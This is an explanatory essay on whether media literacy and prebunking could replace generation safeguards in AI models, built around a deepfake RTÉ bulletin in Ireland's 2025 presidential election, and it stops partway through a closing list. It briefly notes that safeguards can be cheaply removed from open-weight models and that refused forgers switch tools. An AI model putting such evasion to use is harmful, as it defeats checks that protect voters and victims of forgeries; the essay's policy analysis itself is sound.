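# Can Media Literacy and Prebunking Replace Safeguards in Generative AI Models?

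## How literacy programmes and generation safeguards try to prevent harm

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio or video on request. Most people use them for ordinary purposes, but some use them to make false news bulletins, forged recordings of politicians, scam messages, or sexual images of people who never agreed to appear in them. The company that builds a model can reduce this harm at the source by making the model refuse certain requests or by marking what it produces. These measures are called generation safeguards. Schools, charities, governments and online platforms can also teach people to recognise false content and leave it alone. They can do this through media literacy programmes and prebunking, which means warning people about a deception before they meet it.

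Safeguards sometimes block satire as well as deception, and each one restricts only the model it is built into. Literacy training has to reach people one by one, and it leaves the public with work that a developer could perhaps have done once. Whether training could replace safeguards depends on what happens between the making of a false video and the harm it causes. A case from Ireland shows these steps.

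### One false video, step by step

In the last week of Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a Facebook account called RTÉ News AI posted a video of false news in the style of a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. According to The Irish Times (2025), an AI copy of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, who led the polls, had withdrawn. An AI copy of Connolly then confirmed this "with great regret". Finally, a copy of RTÉ's political correspondent said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, would win automatically.

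To generate the deepfake, someone had to get software to imitate the faces and voices of real people. A developer can act at this stage by refusing the request, blocking the finished clip or closing the user's account. The Irish Times and RTÉ did not identify the tool, so it is unclear whether a safeguard failed or the tool had none. RTÉ reported that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies online manipulation, judged most AI content in the campaign to be of low quality but called this deepfake "highly convincing".

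**Distribution and exposure.** Once the clip was on Facebook, the platform had to find it and take it down. According to RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation*, the Electoral Commission requested an urgent review through a channel it had previously agreed with the platforms. The Irish Times reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, removed the account after a newspaper contacted it. By then the video had been up for almost 12 hours, with almost 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. The Irish Post reported that the fake videos had nearly 200,000 Facebook views in total. X left its copies up and labelled them "manipulated media".

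Platforms also failed to act on much of the other content flagged to them in that election. Researchers at EDMO Ireland, the Irish branch of a European network that monitors disinformation, flagged suspect posts and recorded how platforms responded. According to *EDMO Ireland report examines if tech companies acted to protect Ireland's 2025 presidential election* (FuJo, 2026), platforms acted on 13 of the 85 items flagged as electoral disinformation and on half of the flagged AI-generated content. Monitors chose which items to flag, so these figures can't be generalised to all false content.

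Whether viewers believe the video depends on what they already know. EDMO Ireland and a partner network had relaunched a literacy campaign, Be Election Smart, before the vote. The Electoral Commission also ran a countdown to polling day on digital displays across the country from 17 to 24 October, according to Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A voter who had just heard that the election was cancelled might pass a screen showing the true date. The displays taught no skill, but they too could affect whether voters believed the video. Some commenters under the video found it realistic, and others dismissed it as a fake.

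Connolly asked people to report the video and not to share it. The media minister complained that such clips travel through WhatsApp groups, where a platform's label or removal may not reach them. The most important action, staying at home on Friday, was a private one.

A voter who stays home because of a lie loses their vote, whoever wins. If enough people stay home, the result changes or the public stops trusting it. Connolly won with 63.4% of the vote, according to The Irish Times' *Almost half who spoiled vote in presidential election did not like any candidates* (2026). That margin makes it very unlikely that the video changed the winner, but we cannot tell from it how many people believed the video and did not vote.

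Researchers divide this chain into slightly different stages. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, start earlier, with a model's development and diffusion to users, followed by use, initial harm and wider impact. They call all measures that act after diffusion "adaptation" and group them by whether they make misuse harder, stop it from succeeding, or repair the damage. Their examples for election manipulation include criminal penalties, public awareness campaigns and, in extreme cases, rerunning the vote. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, considered only text-generating models and used four stages: building the model, getting access to it, spreading its output, and forming beliefs.

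Goldstein and colleagues put media literacy at the last of these stages, so a literacy programme deals only with content that every earlier protection has let through. It also helps only when the harm depends on someone believing something false, as it did in the Irish case. A forged sexual image, by contrast, can hurt its victim even when every viewer knows it is fake.

### What literacy programmes and prebunking teach

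Media literacy is a loose term. Since 2007, UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has promoted "media and information literacy" as an umbrella term for several older fields. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2024), in *Interventions to Combat Misinformation*, distinguish these fields by emphasis. Media literacy covers bias, advertising and how media are made; information literacy covers finding and judging sources; news literacy covers how journalists produce news; and digital literacy covers navigating the internet. A programme can be a school course that lasts months, a series of daily text messages, or a single graphic with tips such as checking a source's credibility. Many courses teach lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what other sites report about its source, and an Irish voter with that habit would have checked RTÉ's own website.

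Psychologists class all this as "boosting" because it tries to improve people's competence without changing their surroundings. A "nudge" changes the surroundings, for example by having an app ask users to think about accuracy before they post. Boosting requires people's cooperation, which protects free choice but means that those who take no interest in the course get nothing from it.

Prebunking is usually shorter and more pointed. Its main theory, inoculation, comes from work that the social psychologist William McGuire and his colleague Demetrios Papageorgis published in the early 1960s. McGuire reasoned that, as with a vaccine, a weakened dose of a persuasive attack should prepare the mind for the full one. An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them (the forewarning) and explains in advance why the misleading message is wrong (the pre-emptive refutation). *A Practical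 Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) recommends adding a "micro-dose", a weakened example that helps people recognise the real thing. For the Irish video, a forewarning could have told voters to expect fake bulletins in the final week. The micro-dose could have been a few seconds of an openly labelled imitation newsreader, and the refutation a reminder that RTÉ would carry any such news on its own channels.

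Early prebunks often dealt with single claims, which is difficult because the writer has to know the claim before it spreads. In that example, few people could have guessed that a forger would announce Connolly's withdrawal three days before the vote. Harjani and colleagues therefore advise prebunking narratives or techniques. Prebunking a narrative, such as the idea that climate scientists disagree about the human role in warming, can weaken many separate claims that rest on it. The techniques they list include emotional manipulation, attacks on a person instead of an argument, false choices between two options, and impersonation, which the Irish video used.

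*Interventions to Combat Misinformation* recommends prebunking a specific issue when practitioners can predict what people will soon see, such as claims of fraud around an election, while technique-based prebunks cover more ground less precisely. Reading a text or watching a video is "passive" inoculation. In "active" inoculation, people work out the counterarguments themselves, often through a game such as *Bad News*, where the player runs a disinformation operation and learns six of its tricks. Jigsaw, which helped to write the practical guide, is part of Google, which also builds generative models. Google therefore has an interest in defences that act on the audience, which is relevant when weighing the guide's list of prebunking's advantages.

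### What developers can do at the model

Generation safeguards work in several ways, and developers usually combine them.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as putting invented words in a real politician's mouth. Filters are separate programs that check the user's request, the model's output or both, and block what breaks the rules even if the model would have complied. Developers also monitor how accounts behave over time. One request for a fake bulletin may pass, but a hundred reveal the misuse, and the developer can then shut the account. Monitoring works only while people reach the model through the developer's own servers. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams with the weights can cheaply remove safeguards.

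All three also stop some legitimate work. A filter against cloned newsreaders will also block a comedy programme. This is the main reason a developer might want to know whether a trained public could make the filter unnecessary.

In provenance marking, the developer attaches evidence that content came from AI but does not block the content. The evidence can be a visible label, signed metadata that travels with the file (commonly using the C2PA standard), or a watermark that people cannot see or hear but software can detect. Google opened the public detector for its watermark, SynthID, to everyone in October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The detector reads SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). When the Connolly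 video appeared, only selected testers could use the detector.

If the checker finds a mark, that is strong evidence that the file is synthetic, but finding none means little because a forger can use a tool that leaves no mark. OpenAI's similar checker for images and audio detects OpenAI's signals only in files made with its own tools. Generated text is even harder to identify. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make it identifiable by machine, but OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

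Marking AI-generated content relies on both the developer and the audience, because the developer's mark protects people only when a platform, a journalist or a viewer checks for it.

### How a trial measures success

Researchers test whether a programme works by running a randomised trial, in which chance decides who receives it. They later give everyone the same test and compare the two groups' average scores. Because the groups were formed by chance, researchers can attribute a difference too large for chance to explain to the programme. Field trials take place where people live, study or browse. Researchers often assign whole classrooms or villages together in these trials so that participants do not pass the lesson on to the comparison group.

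Researchers measure different steps of the chain. For belief, they ask participants to rate a mixture of true and false items, then calculate discernment, the gap between the ratings of the true items and the false ones. In an invented example, an untrained group believes 70% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones, so its discernment is 30 percentage points. If a trained group believes 70% and 30%, discernment has risen to 40 points. If it believes 60% and 30%, discernment is still 30 points and the course has only made people more doubtful of everything, a shift that researchers call response bias.

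To measure sharing, most studies ask people whether they would pass an item on. These answers are easy to collect, but people may say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Observed behaviour, such as what participants post or which sources they click, is better evidence but harder to get. In *Countering Misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter (2023) write that it is still unclear how far success in the laboratory carries over to the real world and how greater competence changes behaviour. They add that studies are difficult to compare because their measures vary so much.

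Researchers report the size of an effect in one of two units. Percentage points suit yes-or-no outcomes: a fall from 40% to 30% is 10 points, or a quarter of the original level. For scores on a scale they divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread:

effect in SD = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ SD

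An effect of 0.3 standard deviations (SD) moves an average person from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of the untrained group. The same number of SDs can mean very different changes in belief. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share answering yes. A drop of 0.2 SD is therefore about 10 percentage points when 40% of people believe a falsehood, but about 4 points, or most of the believers, when 5% do.

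A course's overall effect also depends on attendance. If half of the people invited attend, and the course cuts false belief by 10 points among them, the average fall across everyone invited is 5 points, known as the intent-to-treat effect. This figure should matter more to a developer than the one for attendees, because a false video also reaches people who skipped the course.

### What replacing a safeguard would mean

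A trial can show that training helps without showing whether a developer could drop a safeguard as a result. That question has three possible answers.

Media literacy and prebunking could fully replace a safeguard only if removing it caused no extra harm once the public was trained. A video model could then make a fake RTÉ bulletin on request, and no more voters would stay at home than if it had refused. For that to happen, the training would have to reach nearly everyone who might see the clip, last until polling day, and leave almost no one fooled.

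If training partly substituted for a safeguard, removing the safeguard would still add harm, but less than it would with an untrained public. A developer might loosen its rules where the remaining harm was small, such as for obvious political satire, and keep them strict for imitations of real broadcasters in the weeks before a vote. The right rules might differ between countries, depending on who had received the training.

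Training is a complement if it adds protection without removing the need for the safeguard. It might mainly help people recognise what safeguards cannot stop, such as videos from an open-weight model whose user has removed its safeguards. A developer would then have a reason to pay for literacy programmes but no reason to relax its filters. Training can also make a safeguard more useful, for example by teaching people to check for a watermark and that a missing one proves nothing. Bernardi and colleagues use the word "complement" for adaptation in general. They argue that developers' controls cannot manage the risk alone, but this does not imply that society could manage without those controls.

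If a course halved belief in false headlines, that result would be equally consistent with partial substitution and complementarity. Telling them apart requires knowing what happens when the safeguard is removed, which depends partly on how forgers respond. If people refused by one model switch to another, an effect known as displacement, then the refusal was preventing little harm, regardless of how media-literate the public was.

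## The case for relying on audiences and other defences outside the model

People who want to shift responsibility away from model developers rarely think that teaching the public to spot fakes would be enough. They want to rely mainly on defences downstream of the model, such as spam filters, platform rules, newsrooms and schools, and less on refusals and output filters. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed this position in the most detail. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, whose dangers societies manage mainly where people use it.

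### What a model cannot know about a request

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to model safeguards is that harm depends on context, which the model often lacks. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal uses an email to trick someone into giving up a password. The attacker can ask a model to summarise an employee's public profile and then to write that person a friendly, persuasive message. A marketing department might ask for the same two things. The fraud is visible only in the attacker's own code, which joins the steps together. A model strict enough to refuse the attacker would also refuse the marketer. Giving the model more personal data to help it judge a user's intent would create something new for attackers to steal.

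They therefore prefer email scanning, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that limit access, and security training for staff. They accept that training a model to refuse slows down casual offenders, but doubt it can ever be the main defence.

This argument is strongest for ordinary-looking text. It is weaker for the Irish deepfake, because a request to make a well-known newsreader announce a candidate's withdrawal contains most of the information needed to judge it. A satirist might make the same request, so some doubt remains, but much less than with a polite email.

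Even perfect safeguards on one model don't stop people from using another. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best AI capabilities and publicly available ones at a few months at most. Eric Rescorla's *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (2026) gives a longer lag, saying that the best Chinese models, which are open-weight, have historically trailed by six months to a year, though some recent ones compete on some tasks. He still reaches a similar conclusion, that guardrails are "modestly effective" on models that a company hosts, that sophisticated users can turn to open ones, and that policy should therefore concentrate on the effects of misuse. Last year's model is good enough for many forgeries, so the exact lag hardly matters for them.

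Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, which inspectors can track. Controlling who has capable models therefore creates a single point of failure, because a leak or a cheaper way to train models could make them available everywhere at once. They argue instead for resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, because it spreads defences across many institutions.

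This argument gives media literacy only limited support. The 2026 essay deals mainly with hacking and biological weapons, and its proposals include rewards for people who report software flaws, security help for hospitals and schools, and better screening of synthetic biology orders. Unlike media literacy, a software patch protects people whether or not they are paying attention. In the 2025 essay, "improving AI literacy" is one item in a long list that also includes research funding, transparency rules and more technical expertise in government. For disinformation, Rescorla instead suggests better ways for honest publishers to prove where their material came from. He warns that much synthetic content cannot be reliably detected once it is circulating, which also weakens the platforms' part of the downstream defence.

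Kapoor and Narayanan also aim their chokepoint objection mainly at limits on who may have powerful models, such as licences or bans on open weights. A developer can refuse to clone newsreaders without such limits.

### Defences that work on any falsehood

A refusal can stop only content that someone asks a model to make, and most known political fakes in 2024 were not made that way. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a count of misinformation about that year's American election by the News Literacy Project, a US education group. "Cheap fakes", made without AI, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. One American video slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur. An Indian one cut the word "not" from a clip of the opposition politician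 Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Viewers in the habit of looking for the original clip could have caught both edits, which no safeguard in a generative model could have prevented.

The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact for *Not the AI election* that AI also did not drive two larger falsehoods in the weeks before the American vote, about people eating pets and about hurricane relief. The counts measure how common each kind of fake was, not how much harm it did, and they predate the "highly convincing" Irish video by a year.

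Media literacy can also fail to catch misleading content. Researchers writing in Scientific American reported that misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination had nearly 50 times as much effect on Americans' reluctance to take Covid vaccines as content that fact-checkers had flagged as false. Much of that coverage came from reputable outlets, including the Chicago Tribune, so a reader who had learned to check a source's reputation would have found nothing wrong.

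Specialists have nonetheless rated media literacy highly. In April 2023, Robert Blair, Jessica Gottlieb and colleagues asked 138 policymakers, practitioners and academics to divide 100 units of funding among 12 ways of countering misinformation in the Global South (low- and middle-income countries). Democratic Erosion's *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024) reports that experts on the Global South rated media literacy the most promising approach, and experts on the Global North put it second. The other options included debunking, training for journalists, warning labels and changes to platforms. None of the 12 was a safeguard in an AI model, so the survey did not compare literacy with refusals.

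The respondents were also making a forecast. Blair and colleagues counted only 16 randomised trials of media literacy, nine of them focused on the Global North, compared with 56 of debunking. They called the difference between expectations and results an "optimism-evidence gap".

In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) advises putting demand-side measures first in Sudan, which has been at war since April 2023: prebunking, AI literacy, more fact-checking, and tiplines to which people can forward suspicious WhatsApp messages. AI-made fakes were still few there, and most false material was text or footage taken out of context, so Mohamed favours defences that work against all of these.

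Mohamed also considers the alternatives hard to carry out. Provenance marking has technical gaps, and platforms spend little of their safety budgets in the Global South. Relying on Sudanese law is risky because a cybercrime provision punishes online falsehoods intended to "diminish the prestige of the state" with four years in prison, flogging or both.

This advice is for the short term and rests on interviews and a small study of comments on X. Mohamed warns that literacy programmes reach people who volunteer for them and may make participants overconfident, and that inoculation games could add to suspicion in a country where people already dismiss real footage as AI. The feasibility ratings cover only what governments, platforms and research institutions could do, so they leave out filters that a developer in California could add without help from anyone in Sudan.

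### Whether more fakes lead to more belief

If people who want falsehoods already have plenty, cutting the supply will change little. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that extra supply spreads misinformation further only if some demand is unmet or supply is short, and they see no evidence of either. Falsehoods are abundant and usually free, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small, active group consumes most, and its members stand out for strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not for better access. Conspiracy theories are also easy to find worldwide, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

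Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, extend this reasoning to elections. To matter, an AI-made falsehood has to get voters' attention amid everything else competing for it, and then persuade them. To show that political persuasion is difficult, they cite a pooled analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political adverts over eight months, with minimal effect.

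They add that a video's source matters more than its production quality. A poor phone clip shared by the BBC will have more impact than a sharp one from a stranger, and AI can hardly make the stranger more trustworthy.

The Irish deepfake is a difficult case for this argument. Its maker imitated RTÉ, a trusted source, and needed only to convince people that there was no vote to attend, not to change their opinion of a candidate. Simon and Altay themselves observe that people accepted the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death almost at once because they trust journalists on such matters. A forged bulletin exploits that trust, and experiments with campaign adverts provide little evidence about how well this works.

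The demand-side case also rests partly on cost. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024 and judged 39 of them deceptive. For each of those, they estimated that someone could have made similar content without AI for no more than a few hundred dollars. PolitiFact reports that the magician who made a fake robocall in Joe Biden's voice said it took him 20 minutes and cost one dollar. A political campaign could easily afford either sum, but the difference matters more to someone who has no budget or wants a thousand versions.

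Legal and reputational risks can also discourage deceptive use. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote rather than attack, to limit those risks. Reputational risk is a weaker restraint on people who run anonymous Facebook accounts, because they have little reputation to lose.

Even if the demand-side argument is right, it does not by itself justify teaching media literacy. In *Rethinking the problem of misinformation and its solutions* (2026), an article in *New Media & Society*, Simon, Altay and Mercier recommend concentrating on the demand for misinformation, building trust in reliable sources and strengthening democratic institutions. They say only that media literacy education "could also help". If few people encounter falsehoods, and those who do have gone looking for them,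 a course has as little to prevent as a filter does. It would also teach a skill to people who may not want to use it.

Proponents of this view limit its scope. Simon, Altay and Mercier rely mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate. Kapoor and Narayanan leave out scams, and they treat non-consensual sexual images and the liar's dividend as separate and real dangers. The liar's dividend is the advantage that powerful people gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

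### What filters cost honest users

The clearest advantage of a media literacy course over a filter is that it doesn't block any content. Half of the 78 election cases involved no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Venezuelan journalists presented critical news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals. In Arizona, a local news organisation made deepfakes to show its audience how easy they are to make. This was a form of prebunking, and a strict filter on political deepfakes could have blocked it. Companies do sometimes impose broad restrictions. Shortly before the 2024 American election, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about it.

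Kapoor and Narayanan also object in principle that restrictions on what AI companies may release burden people who have done no harm in order to stop a few who might. They recall that after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised posting any description of bomb-making online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

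Both precedents concern governments. A company that declines to clone a newsreader's voice has not made cloning illegal, and a comedy writer can try another tool. People who make the free-expression argument also say that forgers can easily switch models. If so, most satirists can too, which weakens the argument. Safeguards restrict speech most when the law requires every developer to use the same filter, or when a few firms control all the good tools.

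Downstream defences raise similar worries. The Cato Institute's *Misleading Panic over Misinformation* criticises governments for recommending or even mandating the use of fact-checkers.

### The facts this view depends on

Two factual claims, if true, would justify relaxing safeguards even if nobody ever took a literacy course:

- People whom one model refuses can easily get something about as good elsewhere.
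- Additional synthetic falsehoods change few beliefs and few actions, because those who want falsehoods already have enough.

A safeguard that does prevent harm is a harder thing to give up. For trained audiences to take over its work, more has to be true:

- Training changes what people believe and do in ordinary life, and the change lasts. It has to work for people with little schooling and for committed partisans, as well as for students and volunteers.
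- Trained people become better at telling true from false, and do not simply doubt everything more.
- They can recognise good synthetic video and audio, or they reliably check it elsewhere.
- The harm depends on someone being fooled.
- Someone pays for the training and delivers it to most of the population before the falsehood arrives.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and they blame its limited capacity to legislate, fund and coordinate. International spending has also been small. According to Democratic Erosion, UNESCO ran 26 media literacy programmes across 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 on a budget of just under $5 million, or less than $200,000 a programme.

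## The case for stopping harmful content at the model, and the case for doing both

People who place the main responsibility on developers start from the argument that safeguards reach more people than training does. A developer who blocks a forged news bulletin protects everyone who would have seen it, whether or not they have taken a media literacy course.

A developer also has more information than a viewer. Irish voters had only the clip to judge, but if the forger used a company's online tool, that company had the forger's prompts and account history. This gap widens as models improve, because imitations become harder to spot while the requests behind them stay as easy to read. Forgers can switch tools, but that takes effort.

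Speed is another reason to act at the model. Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience strategy needs time, and they expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the least careful adopters determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. If they are right, school courses will arrive late. But the least careful developers would also undermine voluntary safeguards, since forgers can use their models instead. Stopping harmful content at the model therefore works best with laws that bind every company.

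### Individual-level and system-level solutions

Many people who want to stop misinformation at its source have social media companies in mind rather than AI developers, but their argument partly applies to AI models too. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) distinguishes policies that help individuals behave better within a system (the i-frame), such as a carbon footprint calculator, from policies that change the system's rules and institutions (the s-frame), such as a carbon tax. Media literacy lessons belong to the i-frame. A law requiring video generators to refuse to clone newsreaders would belong to the s-frame, and a developer's voluntary refusal works similarly because it changes what everyone can do with the tool.

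Both authors are behavioural scientists who spent much of their careers on individual-level measures, and they now think this was a mistake. One reason is that the effects are small. They cite an analysis of all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which covered 23 million people. The average effect was 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges reported in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference.

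Their more serious criticism is that individual-level measures reduce support for system-level ones. In one set of experiments, people who heard about a nudge towards green energy became less willing to support a carbon tax. In Japan, households randomly assigned to report what they had done to save energy also became less supportive of a carbon tax. People who feel they have already acted on a problem may see less need for a law.

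Focusing on individual behavior suits companies that want to avoid regulation. Drinks and packaging firms funded the Keep America Beautiful campaign, with its slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." Industry also lobbied against restrictions on plastic, even though restrictions worked much better than campaigns. After San José in California banned plastic bags, the number of bags in its storm drains fell by 89%. The closest parallel to media literacy is financial education. Chater and Loewenstein quote the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who argued in 2008 that teaching people to cope with complicated financial products shifts blame onto them when things go wrong and deflects calls to regulate the market.

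AI and social media companies fit part of this pattern. Google's Jigsaw helped to write the prebunking guide, and social media platforms run their own literacy campaigns. *Framing the Narrative* studies these campaigns on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X. This does not show that the lessons fail, or that companies fund them to escape regulation. Chater and Loewenstein's evidence of crowding out comes from environmental policy, and the system-level remedy they want for misinformation is much stricter regulation of social media. So their work alone does not show that a literacy course would weaken support for rules on AI developers.

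They also point out that researchers can randomly assign people to a course but can rarely change a whole system for half the population. Policymakers who demand randomised trials therefore end up with better evidence for individual-level measures, whether or not those measures do more good. Literacy programmes have been through more field trials than safeguards have, partly because they are easier to test.

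### What the critics replied

In one of more than 30 replies the journal published, Koppel, Robertson and colleagues argue that individual action often increases support for system-level change, especially when people come to see that action as part of who they are. They also note that the crowding-out effect in the green energy experiments disappeared once people learned how little the nudge achieved. A literacy course could avoid this effect by making clear to students what it cannot protect them from.

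The evidence for this more hopeful view is mixed. Koppel and colleagues cite a survey of nearly 50,000 people in 67 countries, in which those who supported individual precautions against Covid were far more likely to support government measures, but people who feared the virus would probably have supported both anyway. Chater and Loewenstein cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) as showing that green behaviour slightly reduced support for environmental policies, while Koppel and colleagues cite the same meta-analysis as showing no effect.

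The philosophers Alex Madva, Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly object that governments won't pass a new law unless somebody demands it. Voters who know how cheaply anyone can clone a voice, and that developers can refuse to allow it, are more likely to demand rules. Madva and his co-authors also suggest that people may turn to individual measures because system-level ones have failed, rather than the other way round. Chicago, for example, has repeatedly tried to control guns, but its neighbours have permissive laws. A government is in a similar position when it faces a foreign developer or an open-weight model that anyone can download.

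System-level measures can also do harm. Rebecca Brown, an ethicist at Oxford, compares encouraging skiers to wear helmets with requiring resorts to flatten their slopes. Flat slopes would prevent more injuries, but skiers would lose much of what they came for. Similarly, a filter that blocks every imitation of a politician would also block satire. Samuel Johnson and Jason Dana add that large companies often lobby for regulation that shuts out competitors. An expensive filtering requirement could shut out small AI developers.

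In another reply, Ariella Kristal and Shai Davidai, who study management at Columbia, defend individual-level measures but argue that education is usually the weakest of them. In one British trial, discouraging patients from taking unnecessary antibiotics had no effect, while telling doctors that they prescribed more than their peers prevented over 76,000 prescriptions in six months. They also cite a review of 201 studies in which financial education had a negligible effect on behaviour. If media literacy resembles financial education, a warning shown when someone is about to share a video may do more than a lesson they took last year.

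### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent it. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least-cost avoider".

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country of four million adults faces 100 forged bulletins a year. A filter costs the developer €1 million, and the comedians and others whom it wrongly blocks lose another €1 million. A one-hour lesson for every adult costs €40 million if an hour of their time is worth €10, even if the teachers work for free. The useful comparison is:

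cost per clip prevented = total cost ÷ number of clips' worth of harm prevented

If the lesson halves the harm from every clip, it prevents the equivalent of 50 clips, at a cost of €800,000 each. The filter prevents 10 clips at €200,000 each even if nine in ten forgers get around it. It remains cheaper per clip prevented as long as it stops at least three of the 100.

The result depends heavily on what else each measure does. The lesson may also protect people from scams and misleading edits. If only a tenth of its cost counts toward forged bulletins, it costs €80,000 per clip, and the filter has to stop 25 clips to match it. But the developer can use the same filter in every country where people use the model, while each country has to pay for its own lessons.

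Legal scholars have mostly favoured placing the cost on developers. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), economic analyses of ordinary, non-catastrophic AI harms tend to find that developers can avoid those harms at the lowest cost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes a growing consensus on this, with a range of caveats, but does not make the argument itself. The comparison is between developers and the people or firms that use or operate AI, so it does not settle whether developers could prevent deception more cheaply than schools could.

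*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault between AI systems and their users, proposes strengthening liability so that when a company deploying generative AI and its user were both negligent, the victim could collect the full damages from either. This would give companies more reason to invest in safer models, though it could slow small developers. It would help a woman who lost her savings to a cloned voice more than a voter who stayed at home because of a fake bulletin, since the voter would struggle to show a court what they had lost.

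### Who should have to protect themselves

The fairness argument would hold even if lessons cost little. Developers earn money from generative models and users get the videos they asked for, but a voter who has never used these models has to learn to check their output. Millar (2021), in *Misinformation and the Limits of Individual Responsibility*, asks whether there are methods that most people can reasonably be expected to use and that would largely protect them. Lateral reading, for example, requires time, an internet connection, fluent reading and some idea of which other sources to trust. People with little schooling are the least likely to have all of these.

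*The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis* draws a similar distinction in public health between advice about healthy living, which helps only people able to act on it, and changes to the recipes of unhealthy foods, which require much less of the people who eat them. Safeguards in a generative model resemble the recipe changes.

Gipson (2025), in *It's Time to Admit Consumer Education Can't Deliver Tech Accountability*, applies the argument to disinformation aimed at Black Americans. She argues that a stereotype of Black people as uneducated leads researchers to blame individual ignorance, when the causes include school funding cuts, targeted campaigns and algorithms that amplify harmful material. Media literacy then "places the burden on the individual" and excuses the system. Sandra González-Bailón, a social scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, criticizes inoculation for the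 same reason in a feature republished by 1619 Education. In the same article, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel, who co-wrote the reply by Koppel and colleagues, says inoculation is probably the most effective strategy.

Fairness helps more in deciding who should pay than in choosing a measure. A government could tax developers to fund village courses, but villagers would still have to do the checking. If forgers can easily evade a filter, relying on it instead of courses would leave the people with the least schooling exposed and without lessons. Gipson wants teaching materials that community elders help to write, and funded teams that answer disinformation quickly through channels such as WhatsApp groups. She doesn't propose filters in AI models.

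### Doing both

Gipson calls this a hybrid model, and many researchers also favour some combination. In *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) argue that solutions have to be "multi-pronged" because misinformation comes in different types. They distinguish "bullshit", which disregards the truth completely, from "paltering", which misleads without being literally false, and a measure that works against one may fail against the other.

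Tay and colleagues recommend judging each measure by its main effect, its side effects and how hard it is to put into practice. By these criteria, measures that limit the supply of misinformation may be very effective but raise concerns about censorship. Inoculation raises fewer such concerns, but it may miss the people most at risk and make others sceptical of everything. When a falsehood is unlikely to do serious damage, a forceful measure may do more harm than good even if it works.

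For generative AI, the right mix of measures therefore depends on the harm. Model refusals may matter most against a cloned newsreader, while media literacy lessons may matter most against a genuine video with a false caption. A bank's fraud checks may matter more than either against a personalised scam message that looks like ordinary marketing.

Some researchers who study individual-level measures present them as part of a larger effort. In *Toolbox of individual-level interventions against online misinformation*, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine types, including inoculation, lateral reading and warning labels, and described the whole group as one approach to the problem. According to a feature republished by the Pulitzer Center, researchers have begun to test combinations that might reinforce each other, but none claims to have a complete solution.

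Filters and lessons together may also achieve less than their separate results suggest. Filters mainly stop casual forgers, so the remaining fakes may come from more skilled and determined people. Lessons that worked on a typical sample of fakes could then work less well on these. It is easy to agree that both measures should be used, but developers still need to know how strict to make their filters.

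### Where the three views disagree

The audience-first, developer-first and combined views make different predictions about six questions:

- Do lessons work for people with little schooling?
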